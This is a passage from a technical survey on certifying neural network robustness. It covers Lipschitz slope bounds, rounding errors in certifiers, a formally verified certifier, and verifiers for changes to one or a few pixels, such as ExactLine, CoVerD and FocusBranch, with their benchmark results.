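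|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · |t − s|.

If K holds over the whole box, S_i is at most K times the length of input i's range.

A ReLU network isn't smooth, because each unit has a kink where it switches on. But a straight path crosses finitely many kinks, and the score is linear between them. The bound holds on each piece, so adding the pieces gives the bound for the whole path. If the path runs along a kink instead of crossing it, we can shift the path slightly to one side and use the continuity of the score. So it is enough to bound the slope wherever it exists. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) proves the matching result for when all inputs can change at once, which is that the network's largest rate of change is exactly the slope of its steepest linear piece.

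Kinks can still cause errors in software. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that common programs give the ReLU a single fixed slope at 0. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, a program adds the slopes of the two units and gets 0 or 2, depending on whether it sets the ReLU's slope there to 0 or 1. A search that recorded 2 would report an invalid lower bound on the steepest slope. To be safe, a method that bounds slopes from above allows every value between 0 and 1 at the kink.

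### One input or all of them

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the score never changes by more than L times the distance between two input vectors. Its size depends on how we measure distance, usually as the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the Euclidean distance, or the sum of the absolute changes. If only one coordinate changes, by an amount δ, all three distances equal δ, so any Lipschitz constant also bounds the slope with respect to a single input.

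A Lipschitz constant may be a very loose bound on the slope with respect to one input. For the linear score 1.2x_1 + 0.9x_2 + 0.5x_3, the smallest valid constants are 2.6, 1.58 and 1.2 for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 distances, while the slope in x_3 is only 0.5. If a score has 784 inputs with a weight of 1 each, the constants are 784, 28 and 1. The ℓ∞ constant is so large because it covers the case where all the inputs change at once and every change moves the score in the same direction. The ℓ1 constant always equals the steepest slope in any single input, so it doesn't grow with the number of inputs, but it still overstates the effect of the less important ones.

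Most published results use the first two distances, so they help in judging how well the methods work but usually do not give the numbers one would want for S_i.

### Multiplying slopes through the layers

The slope of the score with respect to an input is the sum, over all routes from that input to the output, of the product of the weights and unit slopes along each route. The weights are fixed, so only the unit slopes are uncertain. A verifier first computes a range for each unit's input z over the region. The unit's slope is 1 if z is never negative and 0 if z is never positive. Otherwise, the verifier can only bound the slope between 0 and 1.

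Fast-Lip, a method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, combines these ranges one layer at a time. The result is a lower and an upper limit on the slope in each input. Multiplying ranges in this way loses information, as a network with one input between 0 and 1 shows:

f(x) = ReLU(2 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(x − 1/2)).

Its slope is 2 up to x = 1/2 and −1 after that. The first inner unit is always on. Interval bounds don't determine whether the second inner unit and the outer unit are on, so we write t and s for their slopes, each between 0 and 1. Working back from the output, the score changes at a rate of 2s with respect to the first inner unit, which is between 0 and 2, and −3s with respect to the second, which is between −3 and 0. Multiplying the second range by t and adding the two gives a slope between −3 and 2. But a slope of −3 is impossible, because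 it would require the outer unit to be off for the first inner unit and on for the second.

RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), introduced as an improvement on Fast-Lip, avoids this. The rate −3s is never positive, so the total slope, 2s − 3st, is lowest at t = 1 and highest at t = 0. RecurJac substitutes these values before it bounds s. The limits become −s and 2s, which gives the exact range from −1 to 2. In a deeper network, fixing t lets the program merge two layers of weights into one and repeat the procedure on a shallower network. If a unit could affect the score in either direction, RecurJac falls back on multiplying ranges.

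Zhang and colleagues tested RecurJac on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour images. The largest network had ten layers and 7,808 hidden units. In small regions around an image, RecurJac's Lipschitz constants were up to a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. In large regions, RecurJac's constants levelled off but were still orders of magnitude smaller than a simple bound, the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the most it can stretch a vector. These comparisons used one randomly chosen image per data set.

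A second test measured how much every pixel could change without the runner-up class overtaking the predicted class, averaged over 100 images. On an ordinary three-layer digit classifier, RecurJac certified changes of 0.0226 and Fast-Lip 0.0180. On a four-layer network trained to resist attacks, RecurJac certified 0.0735 and Fast-Lip 0.0423.

For the largest network, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one bound on one processor core, and Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. Two versions that start from the inputs instead of the output were sometimes slightly tighter, but one took an hour and the other took five. Much of that time comes from repeating the procedure for thousands of inputs, and bounding the effect of one pixel would require only one repetition.

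Knowing the sign of a slope can also reduce the search. If the slope in input i is never negative over the box, the score never falls as that input rises, so the largest change always comes from moving the input from one end of its range to the other. This fixes its old and new values and leaves only the other d − 1 inputs to search.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound for slopes

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that RecurJac is a special case of a tighter method, so RecurJac is now mainly of historical interest. The paper treats the calculation of the slope as a second network attached to the first, and bounds it with linear relaxation. The new difficulty is bounding the product of a rate J and an undecided unit's slope, a product that lies between 0 and J. The difference between the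 outputs of two copies of a ReLU likewise lies between 0 and the difference between their inputs, so the same pair of lines encloses both.

Shi and colleagues then tighten the bounds by splitting on the states of units. On tiny networks their bounds were comparable to exact ones, and the method also handled convolutional image networks too large for earlier methods. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the method's bounds as nearly as tight as those from an exact mixed-integer program.

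Splittgerber's program, ExLipBaB, runs branch and bound until the answer is exact. It splits the input space along the boundaries where units switch. Once no unit switches within a part, the slope there is constant. The program also handles units other than ReLUs, such as MaxMin, which outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair of values.

Splittgerber compared the exact constants with LipSDP, a widely used method for bounding them. If a ReLU's input changes by Δz and its output by Δr, then Δr(Δz − Δr) ≥ 0, because the output moves in the same direction as the input and no further. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative number and adds the results, choosing the multipliers so that the sum implies the smallest bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding these multipliers is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle.

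| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Type | Product of norms | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9 | 32 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone | 9 | 32 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 min |
| Wine | 11 | 24 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine | 11 | 48 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 min |
| Bike sharing | 13 | 44 | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 11 h |

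These constants use Euclidean distance and let all inputs change. Splittgerber also trained 20 ReLU networks to compute |x|, which has only one input, so the constant is the single-input slope. The exact value averaged 1.15, LipSDP gave 1.62 and the product of norms gave 3.12.

Exact computation becomes impractical even for very small networks. For the wine network with 48 units, it took six minutes with MaxMin units but hadn't finished after 12 hours with ReLU. Restricting the MaxMin version to a smaller region, with every input between −0.1 and 0.1, cut the time to 5 seconds and the constant from 4.23 to 3.32.

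The same experiments show how close sampling comes to the exact value. Splittgerber computed the slope at five million grid points and took the steepest. This gave 1.677, or 96% of the exact value, on the wine network with 24 ReLUs, but 1.629, or only 39%, on the one with 48 MaxMin units. With 11 inputs, a grid of five million points allows only about four values per input.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) makes the semidefinite approach practical for deep networks by solving one small problem per layer, so the time grows only in proportion to depth. It also uses the region and the bounds for earlier layers to limit each unit's input. This may narrow the range of the unit's slope, which would tighten the bounds for later layers.

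In a test on a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10^10, while the slope at the centre of the region was 0.0015. As the region shrank, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the slope at the centre. The true constant can't be below that slope, so the bound was nearly tight, though only for very small regions. On a trained digit network with three hidden layers, the method certified changes 6.14 times as large, on average, as the product of norms did.

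One of their theorems directly bounds the slope with respect to a chosen input. The calculation uses only that input's weights in the first layer and is otherwise unchanged. Their experiments, however, let all inputs vary.

Training can also limit the slope in advance. If it keeps every layer's norm at 1 or below, the product of norms is at most 1, and S_i can't exceed the length of input i's range. Goujon (2026) proved in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* that ReLU networks trained this way can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired on any bounded region. Researchers had doubted that these networks were flexible enough, because they can't represent |x| exactly. The slope limit applies equally to all inputs, though, so it doesn't single out a protected attribute or a feature that an attacker can easily change.

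### A steep step

Even an exact slope can give a poor bound on the change. Let

f(x) = ReLU(100x − 50) − ReLU(100x − 51),

with x between 0 and 1. The score is 0 up to x = 0.5, climbs to 1 at x = 0.51, and stays there. The largest possible change is 1. But the steepest slope is 100 and the range has length 1, so the slope bound is 100. The calculation assumes that the score could climb at its steepest rate all the way across, when it does so for only a hundredth of the way.

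Classifiers can easily have steps like this, because training pushes scores apart on either side of a decision boundary. Computing the slope more accurately would not help, since 100 is already the exact value.

The solution is to cut the range of x into slices, bound the slope in each, multiply each bound by the slice's width, and add the results. With two slices, both units are off in the first slice, so the slope there is 0. In the second slice, the first unit is on and the second unit may be on or off, so the slope is between 0 and 100. This slice has width 0.5, so it contributes at most 50.

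| Slices | Slope bound on the change | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

The cuts happen to line up with the step here. In general, n slices give a bound of at most 1 + 200/n, because only the slices that touch the step contribute. Interval bounds on the score itself need more cuts. With 100 slices they still allow a change of 2, because near x = 1 they are computed as if the two units' outputs were independent. Bounding the slope avoids this problem because the two units' slopes cancel exactly.

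Adding up the slices matters because ordinary branch and bound on the slope takes the maximum over all parts, and one part always contains the step, so its bound stays at 100. Adding also lets a rise in one slice offset a fall in another, as long as the program keeps the signs and considers every pair of first and last slices. Smith and colleagues' algorithm follows a change through a row of cubes in much the same way.

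Zhang and colleagues use a related refinement for a fixed base point. They bound the slope in a series of growing regions around the point and add up the contributions from each increase in radius. This helps if the score is flat near the base point, but once a region reaches the step, every larger region contains it too, so the step's steep slope counts toward every further increase in radius. In the example, the refinement gives a bound of about 50 when the base point is x = 0, however finely one divides the radius.

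For the global S_i, slicing x_i alone may not be enough. If the step's position depends on the other inputs, as it does when the decision boundary is slanted, a thin slice of x_i may still contain the step for some of their values, so the program has to slice those inputs too.

### Rounding errors and a verified certifier

A proof that a method is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which store only a limited number of digits. In theory, LipSDP's result can't be below the true constant, but for the bike-sharing network above, the solver returned 5,895 when the exact value was 10,802. A certificate based on that number would have been invalid. Xu and Sivaranjani check each solution their solver returns and switch to a closed formula if the solution fails the check. This guards against this kind of error but not against rounding in the check itself.

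Tobler, Syeda and Murray found more such errors in the program that accompanies *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. They describe them in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). The program computes a Lipschitz constant for each margin between two classes, and certifies a prediction if no change within a chosen distance can close the margin. It had three flaws:

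- To avoid dividing by zero, it added a tiny number to the length of a vector. With very small weights, this made the computed constants far too low. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit network and doubled those in the next, which barely changes the network's behaviour. The program then certified nearly all of the 10,000 test images, and attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the certified ones.
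- It certified any input for which all classes had the same score, although the slightest change can alter the class there.
- With weights near 10^−38, rounding reduced the constants to exactly 0, so the program certified every prediction against changes of any size.

Only the third flaw comes directly from floating-point arithmetic, but all three led to false certificates even though the underlying theory was sound.

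Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Their certifier represents numbers as fractions of arbitrarily large integers, so its calculations have no hidden rounding errors. When it rounds numbers to save time, it adds a bound on the error to the result.

It also replaces the power method, the usual way of computing a layer's norm. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights and approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small. The new certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never less than the norm. Each step then multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, computes the same quantity for the result, and takes a root to undo the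 multiplication. For a layer that multiplies one input by 4 and another by 3, the norm is 4. Gram iteration gives 5, 4.28 and 4.05, while the power method, starting from the vector (1, 1), gives 3.54 and then 3.78.

A Lipschitz constant for the margin between two classes is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weights. On a digit network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, computing the constants took 17 minutes, and each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier proved 95.74% of the test predictions robust to changes of Euclidean size 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Attacks failed to change 97.46% of the predictions, so the true share of robust predictions lies between 95.74% and 97.46%. The gap is small because training had kept the network's Lipschitz constants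 low. For a network with 1,536 hidden units that classifies small colour images, computing the constants took 19 hours, and the certifier proved 46.12% of predictions robust.

These certificates allow all pixels to change at once. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a certificate for a distance of 0.3 covers changing any one pixel by 0.3, but not changing it from black to white. A version for one input could replace the first layer's norm with the length of that input's column of weights, which is never larger and may be much smaller.

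The verified certifier's proof treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, a gap that Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. As an extreme example, suppose one unit adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input, so moving the input from 3 to 5 changes the output by 2. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers of this size are 8 apart, so the sums round to 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the output changes by 8. A certificate for the deployed network would have to add a proven limit on these rounding errors to the bound. The certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, and its proof assumes a few standard theorems of linear algebra.

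## Image classifiers: changing one pixel or a few

The slope-based certificates for images cover small changes to every pixel. Repainting a single pixel leaves the rest of the image alone but can turn that pixel from black to white. Verifiers for such changes usually work on a local problem. They check whether setting any one pixel of a given image to any value can change the class, that is, whether the predicted class's margin over another class can fall to 0. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, this amounts to 784 problems, one per pixel, each with one unknown number.

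### Tracing the network along a line

As one pixel goes from black to white, the image moves along a straight line through the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show how to compute a ReLU network's output at every point of such a line. Their algorithm, ExactLine, works one layer at a time:

1. Compute the input z of each first-layer unit at both ends of the line. In between, z changes at a constant rate. If it has opposite signs at the two ends, the unit switches at exactly one point, a fraction z_start/(z_start − z_end) of the way along.
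2. Cut the line at all these points. The first layer is linear on each piece.
3. Treat each piece as a new line and repeat the process for the next layer, until the last layer.

The score is linear on each of the final pieces, so its highest and lowest values occur at the cuts or at the ends of the line. Running the network at those points gives the exact largest change in the score that the pixel can cause.

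Sotoudeh and Thakur's example is a small loan network with two outputs, ReLU(−1.7a + m + 3) and ReLU(2a − 1.3m + 3), where a is the applicant's age and m is income in thousands of dollars. Suppose age rises steadily from 20 to 30 while income rises steadily from 30 to 50. The first unit's input rises from −1 to 2, so its output is 0 for the first third of the path and then rises steadily to 2. The second unit's input falls from 4 to −2, so its output falls steadily from 4 to 0 over the first two thirds and then stays at 0. Four runs of the network, at the two ends of the path and the two points where a unit switches on or off, are enough to determine the outputs along the whole path. The method is the same when only one input changes.

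For a network with l layers of d ReLUs each, the number of linear pieces along a line grows at most in proportion to d^l. For a fixed depth, this is polynomial in the width, whereas the number of on-off combinations doubles with every unit. Most units never switch along a line, and ExactLine often took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. At three seconds per line, checking all 784 pixels, with one line for each, would take about 40 minutes.

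Sotoudeh and Thakur traced lines from a black image to a small colour photograph, along which every pixel changes. These lines had between 2,583 and 14,065 pieces on average, depending on the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test lines along which only one pixel changes, but these should be among the easier ones to trace, at least in convolutional networks, where one pixel feeds only a small share of the first-layer units.

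Tracing can also reveal behaviour that sampling misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur varied only one input to an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, the distance to the other aircraft. They found a stretch of distances where the network advises a strong left turn, in the middle of a range where it otherwise advises a weak one. A plot of evenly spaced samples did not show this stretch. They also checked integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages the slopes along a line between two images. The usual sampled estimate of this average was off by 24 to 45%.

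A program can try every one-pixel change to an image with 256 grey levels, so tracing the network's output along a line adds only the results for values between those levels. A colour pixel consists of three numbers that can change independently, so its possible values fill a cube instead of a line. ExactLine doesn't cover a cube, but a general verifier can bound the network's output over one.

### Why several pixels are much harder

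Bounds for changing single pixels of an image can't be added to get a bound for changing two, because the second pixel's bound may not hold once the first pixel has changed. A verifier therefore has to consider the pixels together, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of pixels changed.

| Pixels that change | Ways to choose them from 784 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
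| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80 million |
| 4 | 15.6 billion |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| 6 | 320 trillion |

Each choice of pixels defines a box of images in which those pixels vary and the others stay fixed. Bounding the output of a small digit classifier over one box takes about 16 milliseconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, checking every choice of four pixels would take eight years, and every choice of five would take 1,200 years. A practical verifier therefore has to cover many choices with each bound.

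### Adding only the largest contributions

Linear relaxation can cover every choice of pixels at once. The verifier needs the highest and lowest values of the linear functions that enclose each unit's input. To find the highest value when every pixel may change, for example, it starts from the function's value at the given image and adds the largest increase each pixel can cause. If at most t pixels may change, it adds only the t largest of these increases.

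Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) call this rule top-t in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. Earlier researchers had used it for grey images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to any range of values and to colour images, where a pixel's contribution is the sum over its three colour values.

In one example, three inputs each range from −1 to 1, and the base point is (−0.3, 0, 0.65). One unit computes 2y_1 − 3y_2 + 7y_3, which is 3.95 at the base point. Changing only the first input can lower this value by at most 1.4, when the input moves from −0.3 to −1. Changing only the second can lower it by at most 3, and only the third by at most 11.55. The most that each input can raise the value is 2.6 for the first, 3 for the second and 2.45 for the third.

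| Inputs that may change | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12 | 3.95 + 2.6 + 3 + 2.45 = 12 |
| Any two | 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 | 3.95 + 2.6 + 3 = 9.55 |
| Any one | 3.95 − 11.55 = −7.6 | 3.95 + 3 = 6.95 |

These values are exact because the unit's input is a linear function, and the narrower ranges tighten the relaxation of the ReLU that follows. In the example, the goal is to prove that the network's output is never negative. When all three inputs may change, the verifier can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 32. When two may change, the top-t rule narrows the range to 0.05 to 31.15, which proves that the output stays positive. The same proof covers a change to any one input.

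### The convex hull

The set of images that differ from a given image in at most t pixels is not convex, because a straight line between two of its members can leave the set. For example, when t = 1, one image may differ in the top left pixel and another in the bottom right, but the image halfway between them differs in both. The smallest convex set that contains all the images in the original set is their convex hull.

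Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe this hull exactly. They divide the change in each pixel's value by the largest change its range allows in that direction, which gives 0 for an unchanged pixel and 1 for a pixel at the end of its range. The hull consists of all images within the allowed ranges for which these fractions add up to at most t.

A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's hull, so top-t is also exact for the hull. A verifier that uses only linear functions of the pixels therefore can't exclude the extra images in the hull. With t = 1, its proof has to cover large changes to one pixel and also faint changes to the whole image, such as moving all 784 pixels 1/784 of the way to black or white.

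Dropping the allowed ranges and keeping only the limit on the sum of the fractions gives a simpler set. With 20 inputs and two changes, its volume is only 0.002% larger than the hull's, but its bounds can be much looser because it lets a single pixel move t times as far as its range allows. The verifier then adds t times the largest contribution instead of the t largest ones. In the example with three inputs, the lowest value for two changes falls from −10.6 to 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, which is lower than the value when all three inputs can change freely. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tests, the simpler set also gave worse results than the full box when more than four pixels could change, although the box has a far larger volume.

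### One bound for all the pixels

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested how often a single top-t bound is enough to certify an image when only one pixel may change. They used the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. Calzone, an exact verifier they had published with a colleague in 2023, had already determined which of these images keep their class under every one-pixel change. The table shows how many of these robust images the single bound certified. Its network sizes come from a later paper.

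| Images | Network | Units | Correctly classified | Robust to any one-pixel change | Certified by one bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fully connected | 1,000 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Digits | Small convolutional | 3,604 | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| Digits | Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 3,604 | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| Digits | Medium convolutional, trained against attacks | 4,504 | 99 | 94 | 43 |
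| Digits | Large convolutional | 34,688 | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Clothing | Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 3,604 | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Clothing | Medium convolutional, trained against attacks | 4,504 | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| Small colour photographs | Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 4,852 | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The exact answer is known here, so if no one-pixel change can alter an image's class and the bound still fails to certify it, the bound is too loose. On the large digit network, one pixel can change the class of only three of the 97 images, but the bound certified none of the other 94. The colour photographs are more vulnerable, and one pixel can change the class of nine of the 70.

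The single bound is probably loose because each unit's range comes from whichever pixel affects it most, and this pixel differs from unit to unit. Suppose only a pixel in the top left corner can switch one unit, and only a pixel in the bottom right can switch another. No one-pixel change can switch both, so at most one of them needs a relaxation for any given pixel. The single bound relaxes both and adds up their errors. In a large network, this happens with thousands of units.

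Dividing up the pixels is more effective than cutting the range of each pixel's values, which would not help much because the bound would still have to cover every choice of pixel. For one-pixel changes, a verifier can, for example, split the 784 pixels into 28 groups of 28 and compute one bound for each group.

### Groups that cover every choice

When two pixels can change, separate groups are not enough, because the two pixels may lie in different groups. The groups have to overlap so that every pair lies together in at least one of them. A collection of groups that contains every choice of t pixels in this way is called a covering design. With seven pixels, for example, seven groups of three are enough to cover all 21 pairs:

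{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 7}.

Calzone is based on this idea. It starts with a covering design with groups of k pixels, where k is much larger than t, and uses a fast verifier to try to prove that the class stays the same even if all k pixels in a group change freely. If the proof fails, Calzone covers that group with smaller groups and tries again. Once a group contains only t pixels, it calls an exact mixed-integer solver. Calzone is therefore sound and complete.

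Larger groups require fewer bounds, but each proof is more likely to fail. To choose the sizes, Calzone tests 400 random groups of each size up to 99 and estimates which sequence of sizes will take the least time.

Finding the smallest possible covering design is an open problem for most sizes. Calzone's designs for four pixels had on average four times as many groups as a known lower limit, and those for five pixels had over eight times as many. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, a verifier that uses much smaller designs. Finite geometry provides very efficient designs, such as the seven groups above, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784 is not one of them. CoVerD therefore starts from a design with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the surplus points from every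 group. For example, deleting points 5, 6 and 7 from the seven groups leaves {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and three groups with a single point. Groups with a single point can't contain a pair, so the other four groups cover all six pairs of the remaining four points.

The resulting groups vary in size, but their average size is the original group size times the share of points kept (3 × 4/7 in the example), whichever points one deletes. The variance of the sizes also has a simple formula. CoVerD can therefore predict how long a design will take without building it, which matters because the largest designs would need over 100 gigabytes of memory.

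In one run, CoVerD had to prove that changing four pixels could not alter the class of a digit. It considered 50 designs, including these two:

| Groups | Average size | Share of proofs that succeed at about this size | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292,561 | 34.1 pixels | 94% | 21.2 minutes |
| 137,561 | 41.3 pixels | 66% | 27.9 minutes |

CoVerD selected the design with more groups because fewer of their proofs would fail. The full proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and required computing 659,326 bounds, about 24,000 times fewer than the number of ways to choose four pixels. No group had to be reduced to four pixels, so it never called the exact solver.

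For robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone when four pixels could change and 5.1 times as fast when five could. It also proved some results for six pixels, a case Calzone had not attempted, within 42 minutes.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then added the top-t rule. CoVerD's proofs had to allow every pixel in a group to change at once, although at most t could change. With top-t, the verifier considers only changes to at most t pixels in the group, so it can prove larger groups. This made the hardest tests run 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast. With up to five pixels allowed to change, it settled in 73 minutes one digit that CoVerD had failed to settle in five hours. The gain was small on the network with 34,688 units, where the slowest image took 217 minutes for three pixels, compared with 251 before.

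### FocusBranch

In CoVerD, every changed pixel has to lie inside the group. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It divides the problem into nodes, each consisting of a set of pixels and a number l, called the level. A node covers every change of up to t pixels in which at most t − l of the changed pixels lie outside the set.

At level 0, a single node covers all possible changes, and its bound is the top-t bound that failed so often in the one-pixel test. At level t, every changed pixel must be in the node's set, as in CoVerD. The levels in between are new. If five pixels may change, a level-1 node whose set contains only pixel 17 covers changes to pixel 17 together with any four others. There are only 784 such nodes, and each covers 15.5 billion choices of five pixels.

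In a slightly adjusted top-t rule, the program first adds the l largest contributions from inside the set, then the t − l largest from all the remaining pixels. For the earlier unit 2y_1 − 3y_2 + 7y_3, the lowest value when any two inputs can change is −10.6. At the level-1 node with only the first input in its set, the lowest value is 3.95 − 1.4 − 11.55 = −9. The level-1 nodes for the second and third inputs still give −10.6, because those two inputs are the worst pair.

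If the bound for a node is too loose, the program splits the node. If the node's set contains more than l pixels, the program covers it with smaller sets, as Calzone does. If the set contains exactly l pixels, the program adds one more pixel in every possible way and raises the level by one. If it proves that the node for pixel 17 is safe, for example, it can skip every pair that includes pixel 17, which can save a lot of work. If the bound still fails once the program has fixed all t pixels, it calls an exact mixed-integer solver, so FocusBranch would settle every question given enough time.

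Before verification starts, a planner samples nodes at every level to estimate how often their proofs succeed and how long they take. It then picks the starting level with the shortest predicted time.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per case, or an hour for the largest network. They left out images they already knew could be successfully attacked within the allowed number of pixels. FocusBranch certified 2,799 of the remaining 3,189 cases and needed the exact solver in only 206 of those.

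With five pixels, it certified 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for CoVerD with top-t and 100 for the original CoVerD. These totals hide a difference between two types of network:

| Networks, five pixels | Cases | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 | 179 | 1 |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 | 196 | 99 |

On fully connected networks, the planner usually started below level t, where a single proof covers many choices of pixels. On convolutional networks, it almost always started at level t, where FocusBranch works much like CoVerD with top-t. Deng and colleagues explain that the linear functions in a convolutional network often depend on only a few pixels. If even one changed pixel can lie anywhere, the bound has to hold when that pixel is one of those few.

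Most of the improvement on convolutional networks therefore comes from processing many nodes in parallel on the graphics processors. Deng and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning the harder tests without parallel processing. FocusBranch still certified more cases on fully connected networks, 292 against 197, but slightly fewer on convolutional ones, 140 against 155.

Given the whole problem directly, the exact solver certified 1,245 of the 1,817 cases on fully connected networks, while FocusBranch certified 1,599. CoVerD with top-t certified 1,235, slightly fewer than the exact solver, so the covering designs had no clear advantage over an exact solver on small fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, the exact solver certified no cases.

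The library auto_LiRPA also implements the top-t rule, but it was unusable as a competitor because a programming error made it certify some images for which successful attacks were known. The rule is sound, but the code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, and some of the networks take inputs on a different scale.

### Attacks and undecided images

Certification gives a lower limit on the smallest number of pixels that can change an image's class, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. Deng and colleagues ran the gradient-based search sigma-zero on the digit and clothing images before verification and recorded the smallest successful attack on each. They also counted attacks that any verifier found. Each correctly classified image falls into one of three groups, shown here for the 11 networks tested with every number of pixels.

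| Pixels that may change | Attack known | Certified | Undecided | Share of images that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 | 88.8% |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 | 79.3–80.2% |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 | 60.6–69.9% |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 | 34.7–61.1% |

With three pixels, every image had either a successful attack or a proof of robustness. Only the proofs could show that Sigma-zero and the other searches had missed no vulnerable image at this size. With six pixels, over a quarter of the images are undecided. Some of them may be robust, and others may have an attack that no search has found. The time limit also affects how many are undecided, because FocusBranch does not attempt a proof if its estimated running time is more than twice the limit. CoVerD's developers gave their verifier five hours per image.

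The number of undecided images depends on training as well as size. Two of the digit networks have 1,000 units each, and Deng and colleagues made one by retraining the other to resist changes to a few pixels. When six pixels could change, each network had 40 images with known attacks, but FocusBranch certified 29 images on the retrained network and only 13 on the original. Retraining made the network easier to verify, but these counts don't show that it became harder to attack.

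Six pixels is still far fewer than the 76 that Smith and colleagues certified for a Gaussian process classifier, though their task was much easier.

Deng and colleagues tested the two most difficult networks with only three pixels changed, on ten images each. On the digit network with 34,688 units, FocusBranch certified eight of the nine correctly classified images, in 13 minutes on average. CoVerD with top-t certified seven. The bounds on this network are so loose that FocusBranch relied heavily on the exact solver.

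The other network classifies small colour photographs. It has only 4,852 units, but changing three colour pixels means changing nine input values. Of the nine photographs it classified correctly, four had a known attack that changes at most three pixels. FocusBranch certified four of the other five and ran out of time on the last.
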